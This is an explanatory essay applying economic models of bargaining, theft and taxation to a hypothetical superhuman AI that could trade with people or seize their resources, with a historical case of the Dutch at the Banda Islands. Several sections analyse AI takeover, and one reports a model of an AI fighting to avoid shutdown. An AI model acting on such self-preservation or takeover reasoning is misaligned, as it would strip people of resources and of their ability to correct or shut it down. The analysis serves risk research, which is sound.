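A powerful ruler also has trouble making promises that people can trust. He can announce a tax of 50 per cent in spring and take the whole harvest in autumn. If the farmers expect this, they plant less, and both he and they end up with less than if they could rely on his promise.

The same difficulty can lead to open fighting between sides that would gain by settling. Suppose each side in the worked model has already armed and there are 100 units of goods to divide. If a battle would destroy a fifth of the goods, each side can expect 40 units from fighting but could get 50 by agreeing to split them evenly. There is nearly always some division that both sides should prefer to a destructive fight.

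One common explanation for why people fight anyway is that each side knows its own strength better than the other's and has reason to exaggerate it. Another is the commitment problem, the difficulty of keeping a bargain when one side will later be strong enough to break it. This can lead to fighting even when there is no misunderstanding. Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit this second explanation to James Fearon (1995), Robert Powell (2006) and their own earlier work.

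In a simple example, two neighbours divide 100 units a year for two years. The stronger neighbour would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight this year, but his rival is growing and would have an 80 per cent chance next year. The winner of a fight takes everything from then on, and fighting destroys 10 per cent of it. If the stronger neighbour fights now, he expects 80 per cent of the remaining 180 units, or 144, and his rival expects 36.

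Both neighbours know they would do better under a bargain that gave the stronger one 150 units over the two years and his rival 50. But even if the rival handed over all 100 units this year, he would still owe 50 next year. By then he could expect 72 from a fight, so he would refuse to hand over more than 28. The stronger neighbour can therefore count on at most 128 in all. That is less than the 144 he can expect from attacking now, so he attacks.

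The problem can arise even when neither side is growing. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-period model, the sides are equal and 200 units are at stake in each period. If they settle in the first period, they must arm again in the second. If they fight in the first, the winner eliminates the loser and never has to arm again, but the war destroys part of the resources in both periods.

Whether they fight depends partly on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's gain is worth today. Suppose that m is 1 and a war destroys 10 per cent of the resources. Spending on arms in the first period is the same either way, so it can be left out. If the discount factor is 1, settling is worth 155 to each side: 100 now and 55 later, after spending 45 on arms. Fighting is worth 180, because each side has an even chance of getting 180 in both periods, so they fight.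 If the discount factor is 0.1, settling is worth about 105 and fighting 99, so they settle.

Patience leads to war in the two-period model because the loser can do nothing afterwards, so a patient winner has more to gain. For the theorem-proving AI, patience favoured renting, since the university could cut off a thief who still needed its machines and a patient thief had more to lose from that. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that in repeated-game models, where the same parties keep meeting, patience usually makes more peaceful arrangements possible.

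### Conditions for taking, and limits of the models

Five conditions in these models affect whether an actor produces or takes:

- The return on production is what the actor gives up by fighting. A high return makes the actor itself less inclined to take, but also gives others more to take from it.
- The return on force depends on how decisive fighting is and how much there is to win. It falls if fighting destroys the goods or if producers switch to things that nobody can capture.
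- Strong defence can make taking unprofitable even for an actor with no scruples, provided that owners can afford it.
- A long time horizon restrains a taker who will need the victim's future output or goodwill, but encourages one who can remove a rival for good.
- The ability to commit allows both sides to keep a bargain that is better than fighting. Without it, they may fight even when they agree about each other's strength.

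A person or an AI system that could either trade or steal would have to weigh the same things. But the models cannot show how large any of these effects is. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions, so nobody could say whether m in a real dispute was closer to 0.5 or to 2. The figures of 33 and 50 units show the direction of an effect and are not forecasts.

The models also do not prove that unprotected people will fight. The basic contest function rules out a peaceful outcome from the start, because it assumes that a side with even the smallest amount of arms completely defeats an unarmed one. Grossman and Kim allowed for fortifications and found that a peaceful outcome was possible. Hausken likewise reversed Hirshleifer's result by changing the assumption about who does the fighting.

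The models also assume that each side wants only goods and has no objection to taking them. Hirshleifer accepted that unselfish people exist, but advised against counting on unselfishness. Experiments can test how far people behave as the models assume. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) discusses the paradox of that name in a handbook of experimental results.

The worked model also assumes that the sides fight only over the goods they produce, and that the 60 or 140 units they start with cannot be taken. This matters when applying the model to machines or land, because a taker who could also capture the other side's workers, land or tools would gain more from winning and could use them in the next fight.

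## Models of an AI that can trade or steal

Economists built their models of fighting and taxing to explain people, gangs and rulers. Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applied the same reasoning to an AI far more capable than any human. The AI gives human welfare no weight. It has a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it needs zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc at the market price, in exchange for money, effort or computing power, or it can steal it. Thompson worked out what the AI would do in four settings where people have different kinds of protection.

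### Credible sanctions

In the first setting, the AI is strong enough to steal but not to escape punishment. It first chooses whether to trade or steal. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it, for example by taking back the zinc, imposing a fine, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade and trade to punished theft, so it will trade if it expects punishment.

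The AI should expect punishment only if, once it has stolen, people would lose less by punishing it than by ignoring the theft. A sanction that meets this condition is credible. Suppose a theft does 30 units of harm, while punishing the AI and recovering the zinc would leave people only 10 units worse off. People would then punish a theft, and the AI, foreseeing this, buys the zinc. If the theft does only 5 units of harm, people lose less by ignoring it, so the AI steals.

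Thompson accepts that people might tolerate small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. But an AI could steal 5 units from each of a thousand owners, and no single owner would find it worthwhile to punish the AI. Together the owners would lose 5,000 units, so they would need a government to act for all of them. The model leaves out this difficulty because it treats humanity as a single player.

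### Flight to a rival AI

In the second setting, the AI is too strong to punish, but other equally strong AIs control the areas around it. People can move part of their zinc production into a rival's area. The local AI can steal everything, or it can "skim", taking little enough that people prefer to stay. If it ever steals everything, people leave for good, and its income is smaller from then on.

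Thompson calls this a "market for theft". Skimming is still seizure under the refusal test, because people cannot keep all their zinc, even though they can choose who takes some of it. Moving helps them only if the rival takes less, which Thompson suggests it might do because it has little use for zinc or is more benevolent. People would gain nothing by moving if all the AIs took equally large shares or agreed not to undercut each other.

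An impatient AI steals everything in the first period anyway and accepts the smaller income. People then leave for the rival, which takes less from them each year than the local AI would have, but this helps them little if the first theft included things they needed to survive.

### A single AI with an encompassing interest

The third setting has one dominant AI, which people cannot punish or leave. Like Olson's stationary bandit, it can take everything once and live on a smaller income afterwards, or take a moderate tax every year.

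Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, T the yearly tax, and s what it can steal in each later year from people who have largely stopped producing. Let δ be its discount factor. A permanent tax is worth T/(1 − δ) to the AI, while stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good as stealing if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), which rearranges to

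δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

The numerator is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of stealing, and the denominator is how much the AI's takings fall after a theft.

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values the tax at 400 and stealing at 190, so it taxes. With a discount factor of 0.5, it values the tax at 80 and stealing at 110, so it steals. The same condition determines whether the AI in the second setting skims or steals, with s as its yearly income after people have moved.

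Thompson expects a superhuman AI to be patient enough to tax rather than steal, because a digital system has no natural lifespan and can restart from a backup. But an AI that could run forever may still lose control of the people it taxes. If a newer system had a 40 per cent chance of displacing it each year, next year's tax would be worth at most 0.6 times as much to it as this year's, so it would steal instead.

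The threshold also rises with the size of the first haul. If the AI could take mines, land and machines as well as the year's zinc, S might be 1,000 instead of 100. The threshold would then be 0.97, and a 4 per cent yearly chance of displacement would make stealing the better choice.

Thompson adds that such an AI might limit its own power, for example by fixing its tax rate or capping its share, so that people would produce more. This would work only if people believed the AI would keep to those limits, and nobody in this setting can enforce them, so the AI faces a commitment problem.

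### Payment before production

In the last setting, the AI has only one opportunity to take from people. This might happen if many AIs had weak claims to the same zinc, so that none could count on taxing it later. Thompson adapted this part from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which modelled trade between armed caravans and weaker villages in precolonial Africa.

In this model, people move first, choosing to produce either a large surplus or only enough to live on. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, there is so little to steal that the AI does better to spend its effort elsewhere. It can then ignore them or pay them in advance for zinc. They deliver the zinc because otherwise the AI would come back and seize what little they had.

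The AI has to wait for its zinc, which makes the trade worth less to it. Let E be the value of an immediate trade to the AI, I the value of ignoring people, and β the discount factor between payment and delivery. Paying in advance is worth βE, so the AI pays if

β ≥ I/E

If E is 50 and I is 30, the threshold is 0.6. An AI with a β of 0.8 values the trade at 40 and pays. An AI with a β of 0.5 values it at only 25, so it leaves people alone to live at subsistence.

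This arrangement can work without a government or repeated dealings, but only if people have little else worth stealing. Leeson extended the model to producers who hold wealth they cannot hide or put off producing. W is the amount the taker could seize at once. If W is more than I, the taker trades only if β is at least W/E. With W at 45 and E still at 50, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If W is greater than E, the taker never trades. People today already own houses, power stations and computers, so withholding future output would protect them only from an AI that had little use for these things.

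An AI that paid in advance could also steal the payment back. In Leeson's account, producers soon used up the cloth, tobacco and alcohol they received, so the traders could not take them back. An AI likewise could not recover an hour of computing it had provided for immediate use, but it could take back money still in a bank account.

### Why trade ranks last, then second

The AI's order of preference changes from setting to setting.

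| Setting | The AI's order of preference, best first | A patient AI | An impatient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible sanctions | Unpunished theft, trade, punished theft | Trades | Trades |
| Rival AIs nearby | Theft, skimming, income after people leave, trade | Skims | Steals, and people leave |
| One dominant AI | Theft, tax, theft from people who produce little, trade | Taxes | Steals |
| A single meeting | Theft of a surplus, trade, ignoring people, theft of subsistence goods | Pays in advance | Ignores people |

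The AI uses the economic means only when people can punish it or withhold what it wants. In the two middle settings, it takes less than it could but still takes by force.

Trade ranks last in those middle settings. With the numbers above, the AI would rather rob people who have mostly stopped producing than trade with productive people, so a year of that trade must be worth less than 10 to it. Thompson ranks theft above trade because a thief does not pay. This explains why stealing 100 units of zinc is better than buying 100, but not why stealing 10 is better than buying 100.

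If the AI could instead pay 50 for zinc worth 100 to it, it would gain 50 a year from trade, which is more than the tax of 40. A patient AI would then trade with people in the third setting, and the threshold for doing so would fall from 0.67 to 50/90, or about 0.56. So people pay a permanent tax in Thompson's result partly because he assumed that trade was worth so little.

The single meeting has the opposite problem. Thompson ranks ignoring people above stealing their subsistence goods, which brings in 10. If trade were still worth less than 10 there, ignoring people would be worth more than trading with them. I/E would then be greater than 1, and no AI would be patient enough to pay in advance. The agreement to trade therefore depends on moving trade from last place to second.

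Leeson's model offers a partial justification. Immediate trade is the caravan's second-best outcome when villagers have plenty to sell, but its worst when they have only small stocks, because the goods are then barely worth the journey. Credit allows the larger trade without villagers keeping a surplus on hand. Thompson's ranking for the single meeting follows this pattern. But in his middle settings, people who trade produce as much as they can, so small stocks cannot explain why trade ranks last there.

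Thompson's payoffs do not support his claim that human welfare gets worse in each successive setting. When the AI pays in advance, people get their highest possible payoff, the same as under credible sanctions, and even if the AI ignores them, they do better than under the tax. People would gain less from advance payment if the price were open to bargaining. Leeson observed that a buyer with no competitors could pay producers barely more than they would have living at subsistence.

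### What counts as avoiding catastrophe

Thompson concludes that an AI would seize everything only if people could not impose credible sanctions, they could not leave, and the AI was short-sighted. It would not be enough for the AI to be powerful and care nothing for people. By the same argument, developers who made an AI short-sighted in the hope of making it safer could remove the last restraint on it. In the example above, the AI with a discount factor of 0.9 taxed people, while the one with a discount factor of 0.5 took everything.

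Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) welcomed the paper as a contribution to a literature that no single paper should settle. How reassuring the paper is depends a good deal on what counts as a catastrophe. Thompson's middle settings avoid one through permanent skimming or taxation. He also applies the reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education whenever this raised the long-run value of their work, and would have no reason for gratuitous cruelty.

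This protects people only as far as their output covers what they need to live. Someone too old or ill to work adds nothing to what the AI can take, so it has no reason to feed them unless their relatives would work less without them. Most people would consider it a disaster if those people starved, even if nobody's output fell.

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people by accident, for instance by polluting. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop. But a self-sufficient AI has little use for a bribe, and if it were too strong to punish, it could accept the bribe and keep polluting.

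All of these results depend on the assumption that the AI's income falls after it dispossesses people, because it cannot replace them. If machines could run the seized mines and bring in 60 units a year, s would be greater than the tax of 40, and the AI would steal however patient it was. Thompson defends the assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, since even an AI that was better than people at mining might leave the work to them and use its computing power for something more valuable.

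### An AI that cannot control its helpers

The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, asked whether a paperclip-making AI would choose to become strong enough to seize things. He started from Piccione and Rubinstein's model of a "jungle" economy, in which everyone is ranked by strength and the stronger can take whatever the weaker have without losing anything. In this model, if an AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it ends up with everything.

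But a new paperclip AI would start at the bottom of this order and would have to spend resources to rise. Suppose ten people hold 10 units each. If the AI must spend 4 units to become strong enough to rob each further person, it robs all ten and is left with 60. If it must spend 1 unit for the weakest person, 3 for the next, then 5, 7 and so on, it stops after five, because robbing the sixth would take 11 units and bring in 10. The AI also needs some resources to begin with, which it might get by persuasion or trade.

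Gans then assumed that an AI can gain power only by building a separate AI that specialises in gaining it. This helper would have a different goal from its maker and would soon be stronger, so it would take the maker's resources along with everyone else's, and no paperclips would get made. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the helper on. It will still build AIs that do research, since these cannot take anything from it by force. Without the power to seize resources, the paperclip AI has to get them through voluntary trade.

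The paperclip AI might try to avoid the problem by giving the helper the goal of handing over whatever it seized. Gans replied that the helper could never be sure it had finished. As long as it saw some chance that its maker needed more, it would have a reason to keep running and gathering power, using resources that could have gone into paperclips.

Gans acknowledged that his result fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal. It may also fail if an AI can run copies of itself. By his definition, a control problem arises only when the maker and the helper have different interests, and an exact copy might share its maker's interests. Thompson set the issue aside by assuming an AI strong enough to control any helpers. Gans's argument also concerns an AI that has to become more powerful before it can take anything. The theorem-proving AI that could already break into a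 university's computers would not need a helper.

### When an AI would fight to avoid shutdown

An AI might also seize control to prevent people from switching it off. Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a threshold for when this would be worthwhile. In the model, the AI earns one unit of reward in each period it runs, and people shut it down with probability p in any period. It can remove this risk permanently by giving up C units of reward once to take control. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds.

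If γ is the AI's discount factor, staying peaceful is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Taking control is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C, because the AI gives up its reward in the first period and then earns one unit in every later period. It therefore fights if

C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in each period, control is worth 99 periods of reward, before subtracting what the AI loses by fighting, and peace is worth 50.25. The AI fights if it would lose less than 48.75 periods of reward by doing so. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, it fights only if it would lose less than about 3.74 periods. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would not fight even if it lost nothing by fighting and the chance of shutdown were 50 per cent.

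Patience makes an AI more likely to fight in Saklakov's model but less likely to steal in Thompson's, because the models differ in what happens to the AI's income afterwards. Thompson's AI loses income by stealing, since people then produce less. Saklakov's earns as much after a takeover as before, so it loses no income by making enemies of people. If a takeover did reduce its income, the most patient AI in the example would have to keep more than about 51 per cent of that income to gain from the takeover, even if it lost nothing else.

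The assumption that the AI is certain to succeed matters nearly as much. If it had only an even chance of winning, and people shut it down when it lost, an attempt that used up no resources would be worth 49.5 to it, slightly less than the 50.25 it could expect from peace.

In Saklakov's model, the chance of shutdown is the same in every period however well the AI behaves, whereas Thompson's sanctions fall only on an AI that has stolen. Because good behaviour does not reduce the risk of shutdown, that risk gives the AI a reason to fight. If people cut the chance of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent in the first example, the highest cost at which the AI would fight falls from 48.75 to about 8. An owner who hopes to deter seizure by threatening shutdown therefore also has to convince the AI that it will keep running if it behaves, which is hard when the owner expects to replace it.

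## Whether people would remain worth trading with

The theorem-proving AI in the earlier example could write software for customers and rent machines with the money, but under present law the money would not belong to it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, *Virginia Law Review*, 2026) points out that the law treats an AI system as the property of whoever created it, with no legal rights or duties of its own. The AI cannot make an enforceable contract, so a customer can refuse to pay it, and if the customer does pay, the owner can take the money. The owner can also forbid it to deal with outsiders, break a promise to give it a share, or delete it.

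An owner could still let the AI use some machine time for its own proofs, but could withdraw that permission at any time. An acquisitive AI therefore has no lawful way to earn resources for its own goal unless its owner allows it.

### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein model what happens when such an AI has goals that partly conflict with people's. A company gains little from a system that shares 40 per cent of its goals if it could have one that shares 80 per cent, so it will want to switch off or retrain the first, and the AI can foresee this. In the model, people and the AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals.

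| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1000 each | AI 5000, people 0 |
| The AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5000 | 3000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do people. Both therefore attack and get 1000 each, although they would have gotten 3000 each if both had ignored the other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

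The numbers are invented and only their order matters, but that order depends on how much a side gains from a surprise attack. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought 2500 instead of 5000, each side would do better by leaving a peaceful opponent alone. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games could describe the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so the table doesn't show that people and AI systems actually face one.

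Threatening the AI with punishment achieves nothing in this game, because the AI already expects people to shut it down, as in Saklakov's model, and a fine would do little to deter a system that owns no property.

Some would say that AI owners are the ones using the political means, because they take the AI's work without paying for it. Salib and Goldstein write that AI companies want to extract "100% of the value" their systems can produce. In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) argues that developers already coerce AI systems by threatening to modify or delete them. She compares the claim that an AI is its owner's property with the same claim about enslaved people, which was never a good argument against their personhood. An owner could reply that he pays for the AI's chips and electricity, though slave owners also paid for food. The charge depends on whether an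 AI's work belongs to the AI. Someone who thinks of an AI as a tool, like a tractor, will not see using it as seizure. Sekatskaya thinks that present systems are only emerging agents, but that more advanced ones with lasting memories and stable characters could be genuine agents.

### What enforceable contracts would change

Salib and Goldstein first consider giving the AI a right not to be deleted. People could still make it work for them. It would get 1500 by obeying and 1000 by fighting, so it would obey, and people would get 3500. But the arrangement is fragile because whatever the AI gains, people lose. If a surprise attack were worth 3999 instead of 5000, people would have to give the AI more than 1000 to keep it from fighting, which would leave them with less than the 3000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI might also doubt that people would respect the right for long.

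Contracts let both sides gain from a trade. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court, whoever delivers first risks getting nothing back, so neither delivers. If a court will enforce the contract, they can complete the trade and both gain. The AI would also need property rights, to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who deliberately damaged it. Without these rights, people's offers would be closer to threats, because people could take the AI's earnings or damage it if it refused.

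A contract in which the two sides promised never to attack each other would not work, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Ordinary trades are small enough for courts to handle.

One trade gives each side 3, while a surprise attack gives the attacker 5000. But an attack can succeed only once, and trade can continue until, after 1667 trades, each side has gained 5001. Salib and Goldstein's final table replaces mutual peace with a long series of trades.

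| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1000 each | AI 5000, people 0 |
| The AI trades | AI 0, people 5000 | More than 5000 each |

The AI now does better to trade if people trade, though it still does better to attack if they attack. The game has two stable outcomes, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

A little suspicion can be enough to prevent trade. An AI that expects to gain 5100 from 1700 trades should trade only if it thinks the chance that people will attack is below about 9 per cent. If it expects 2000 trades, worth 6000, that limit rises to 50 per cent. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people grant the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to threaten anyone. People could have kept everything such systems earned, so giving some of it up would be evidence that they meant to cooperate.

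The figure of 1667 trades also depends on the AI valuing a trade years from now as much as one today. If δ is the discount factor between one trade and the next, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would, in general, simply mean that more trades were needed, but an AI less patient than that would attack however many trades were on offer. To meet this condition, which also applies to people, an AI that traded daily would need a discount factor of only about 0.80 a year, while one that traded once a year would need 0.9994.

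Salib and Goldstein add that the game must have no fixed end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, neither would lose any future trade by attacking at that point. Each would then have a reason to attack before the other did.

### The limit to moderately powerful systems

Salib and Goldstein apply their argument only to moderately powerful AI systems, meaning those with some chance of escaping human control but something to lose in a fight. People can reliably control weaker systems without granting them rights. A much stronger system might have nothing to fear or gain from people, in which case rights would make no difference.

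They expect the moderate range to be wide. To attack people without losing anything, an AI would need cheap weapons that worked too fast for anyone to respond and left mines and factories intact. People facing defeat could still wreck the things it wanted.

One objection is that an AI with property could buy chips, weapons and influence until it was strong enough to attack safely. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights the fight would come sooner, so rights could at worst delay it. They accept that a later fight might be more dangerous, because in an earlier one people might have defeated a weaker AI and learned not to build another. But for rights to do this harm, the AI would have to start out moderately powerful, use its rights to become more powerful, and grow so strong that it neither feared people nor gained from trading with them.

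The reply assumes, as the first table does, that an AI without rights attacks. If such an AI would instead have obeyed, or waited for an opportunity that never came, granting it rights would not have prevented a fight and might have helped it fund one.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI could not invest in weapons or political influence, and it would need human oversight to improve its own abilities. It might also have to report how it used its computing power. It would have no right to copy itself freely or keep its activities private. Once an AI had money and customers, a court could fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business. Because an offence might not yet have harmed anyone, the penalty would depend on how much closer the offence had brought the AI to being uncontrollable.

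People could also make an attack riskier for the AI. Even an unreliable off switch would help, as would a system that crippled the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. Salib and Goldstein think losing that production might harm the AI far more than it harmed people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. If the system were automatic, the threat would not depend on people's willingness to carry it out, but the system might go off by mistake.

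Another objection is that people might find the rights hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein answer that something frightening, such as a failed takeover, would probably prompt the withdrawal, and that people would then unite against AI systems. Such unity would not help against an AI that grew rich and powerful through lawful trade without alarming anyone.

### What comparative advantage promises

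Even with enforceable contracts, trade continues only as long as people have something to sell. At first they could sell land, machines and energy. Once the AI had bought what it wanted of these, they would have only their labour left to sell. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument fails if human labour becomes worthless to AI systems.

Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep people worth trading with. A party has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less than others to make it, even if it is worse at making everything. In their example, a tax lawyer bills $1000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing her own return would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist Noah Smith, who argues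 that a superhuman AI would likewise hire people because its own time or computing power would be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks.

Stuart Armstrong used a similar example to reach the opposite conclusion in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI is far better at both, but they can still trade. The person makes a video and exchanges it for two hamburgers, which he would have needed 20,000 joules to make. The AI spends 10 joules on the hamburgers and gets a video that it would have needed 20 joules to make.

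Armstrong's AI can make a video with 20 joules, and it saves 10 of them by trading with a person for one instead. If it took the 10,000 joules that the person uses to make that video, it could make 500 videos itself. Taxing him would not be much better for the AI than trading, because even if it took every video he made and gave him nothing, it would save only 20 joules on each. The AI therefore has no reason to act like Olson's stationary bandit, who leaves people enough to keep them productive.

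Armstrong supposed that the person could make 100 videos a day and that the universe would last only one day. He thought the AI would then try to seize the person's energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. If a failed attempt ended the trade, the AI would need better odds than that. A successful seizure would bring in a million joules and a day's trade saves 1000 joules, so the AI would need at least a one in a thousand chance. Losing the trade would still be a very weak deterrent.

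Punishment would deter an AI from seizing people's resources much more than the loss of trade would. Suppose that the AI had a million joules of its own and would lose them if the seizure failed. It would then need slightly better than an even chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. Without trade, it would still need an even chance, so nearly all the deterrence comes from what people could take away. Armstrong concluded that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have some other protection, but does not protect them by itself.

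### Land, sunlight and self-ownership

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the argument on a larger scale in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He argues that a superintelligence would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system has so much else in it. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would give up only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sunlight by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would have no reason to pay just because he could easily afford it.

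People might offer to buy the sunlight with their work. Yudkowsky replied that this is like trying to get the $77 by selling Arnault a biscuit. Even if Arnault valued the biscuit at $77, he would not pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere. For the bargain to work, people would have to use the sunlight to make something worth more to the superintelligence than anything it could make with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thought it would be surprising if they could.

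He added that the usual arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that every worker continues to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them. He also mentioned the European settlement of the Americas, where the land could be worth more to the settlers than anything its inhabitants might produce on it.

But if Earth's sunlight is such a small part of the total, a superintelligence would also gain very little by taking it. It would do better to leave Earth its sunlight if it expected to lose more than 4.5 ten-billionths of its income in a fight with people. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds only if the AI can dispossess people at almost no loss to itself or has another reason to do so, such as preventing them from building a rival. Salib and Goldstein also expect trade to fail with an AI that powerful. They differ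 from Yudkowsky mainly in concentrating on the systems that might come before it.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* accepts Yudkowsky's conclusion but objects to how he explains it. In David Ricardo's original example, England needs 220 hours of work to make a unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. They can produce more if each specialises, and each ends up better off than it would be on its own. That comparison makes sense only if each country can refuse to trade and be left alone, so the theory assumes that the partners own themselves. Horses never had this choice, so they were not trading partners who lost their comparative advantage.

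In the essay's example, an English dictator has conquered Portugal. He would still divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend entirely on what he wanted. Comparative advantage explains how to divide the work, but not who gets the product. The theory compares trading with not trading, so it covers only the economic means and cannot show that an AI would prefer trade to seizure.

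### When the AI and people need different things

The best reason to expect continued trade is that an AI and a person may not need the same resources. But Armstrong's person uses energy that the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI with the goal of finding as many prime numbers as possible would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply. If it were short of energy, it would not want to spare any for people.

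But people may remain worth trading with if the AI has plenty of energy and is short of advanced chips. People don't need such chips to live. The AI could pay people in energy or scientific discoveries to maintain its machines, which would leave more of its chips free for finding primes. Making the AI more intelligent would not end this trade, because each hour of chip time would still be worth more to it than what it paid people.

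Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more capable AI might also relieve a shortage of energy, for instance by inventing fusion power. That would help people only if the next shortage were of something they didn't need. An AI short of chips might want to cover farmland with chip factories. For people to remain worth trading with, the AI must also be unable to build robots that maintain the machines more cheaply than people do, counting the chips needed to run the robots.

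Even if people keep a comparative advantage in something, it may not pay enough to live on. Suppose an AI can prepare a tax return for $10, including the cost of the chips, and can serve every client who wants it. The accountant in the earlier example can then charge no more than $10. Her customers still gain by hiring her if she charges a little less than the AI, but even at $10 a return, preparing eight returns a day earns her only $80, which is not enough if food and rent cost her $100 a day.

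Salib and Goldstein also point to evidence that trade encourages peace between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence in recent times. But neither the Israelis nor the residents of those cities could cheaply replace the people on the other side with machines that did the same work.

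### When a patient AI would replace people

Thompson's patient AI taxes people instead of robbing them if it cannot profitably replace them. The earlier example of machines running seized mines left out the cost of building the machines. When we include that cost, patience can make an AI more likely to replace people.

The following calculation uses invented numbers and is not Thompson's. Suppose an AI gets 40 units a year by taxing people. If it removed them and ran their land and mines with its own machines, it would get 50. The change would use up 100 units once, net of anything useful it seized along the way.

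With a discount factor of δ, the tax is worth 40/(1 − δ) and replacement is worth 50/(1 − δ) − 100. Replacement is therefore better if

10/(1 − δ) > 100

which means that δ must be above 0.9. An impatient AI will not spend 100 units now to gain 10 a year, but a patient one will.

Thompson's threshold for taxing instead of looting was about 0.67 in the earlier example, where the AI could take 100 units in the first year and 10 in each later year. The table combines the two calculations.

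| Discount factor | Take everything now | Tax people every year | Replace people | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | 0 | Take everything |
| 0.8 | 140 | 200 | 150 | Tax |
| 0.95 | 290 | 800 | 900 | Replace |

In this example, people keep their land and their work only if the AI's discount factor is between about 0.67 and 0.9. A less patient AI robs them, and a more patient one invests in doing without them. The result would be similar if the AI gained the 40 units a year from voluntary trade.

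The range of patience in which the AI would prefer to tax people depends on the cost of replacing them. If that cost fell from 100 units to 50, the upper limit would fall from 0.9 to 0.8, and at 30 units the AI would not prefer to tax people at any level of patience. If people could raise the cost to 500, for example by ensuring the mines would not survive a takeover, the limit would rise to 0.98. If machines brought in less than the 40 units that people did, even the most patient AI would keep the people. Cheaper and better robots would therefore make people less safe from an AI that had previously left them alone for selfish reasons.

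Replacement also affects Salib and Goldstein's game. Their table fixes the value of a successful attack at 5000, while the gains from trade accumulate with each period. Suppose instead that the winner could also use what it had seized to earn 2 units per period, compared with 3 from trading. Trade would then be only 1 unit better per period, and it would take 5000 trades to make up for not attacking, even without discounting. If the winner could earn 3 units or more, no number of trades would be enough.

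People could replace their trading partner too. Salib and Goldstein argue that companies would switch off an AI because they could have one that served them better. People would still have that incentive if they recognised the first AI's right to trade, because they could destroy it, build a more obedient successor and continue to get vaccines without paying for them. An AI that foresaw this would have less reason to count on 1667 trades.

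## Historical cases of traders who turned to conquest, and of some who did not

The Dutch East India Company bought nutmeg from the Banda Islanders for almost twenty years. In 1621 it removed nearly everyone who lived on the islands and brought in enslaved workers to tend the nutmeg trees. Like the patient AI in the example above, the company had found that it could run a resource without its owners.

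Other traders dealt peacefully with weaker people for a century or more. To compare them with the traders who turned to conquest, we need to know what each trader wanted, what he would have spent or lost by using force, whether the other side could resist or leave, who could punish him, and how long he expected to stay. In the cases that ended in conquest, it also helps to know what had changed shortly before.

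### The Dutch at the Banda Islands

In the early 1600s, the Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia, were the only known source of nutmeg and mace. About 15,000 people lived there. They had no king, and leading men known as *orang kaya* dealt with foreign merchants. From 1602 the Dutch persuaded some of these men to sign contracts that gave the Dutch East India Company the sole right to buy nutmeg, at fixed prices. The islanders kept selling to Javanese, Malay and English merchants as well. They grew little food, and Asian merchants brought them rice and cloth.

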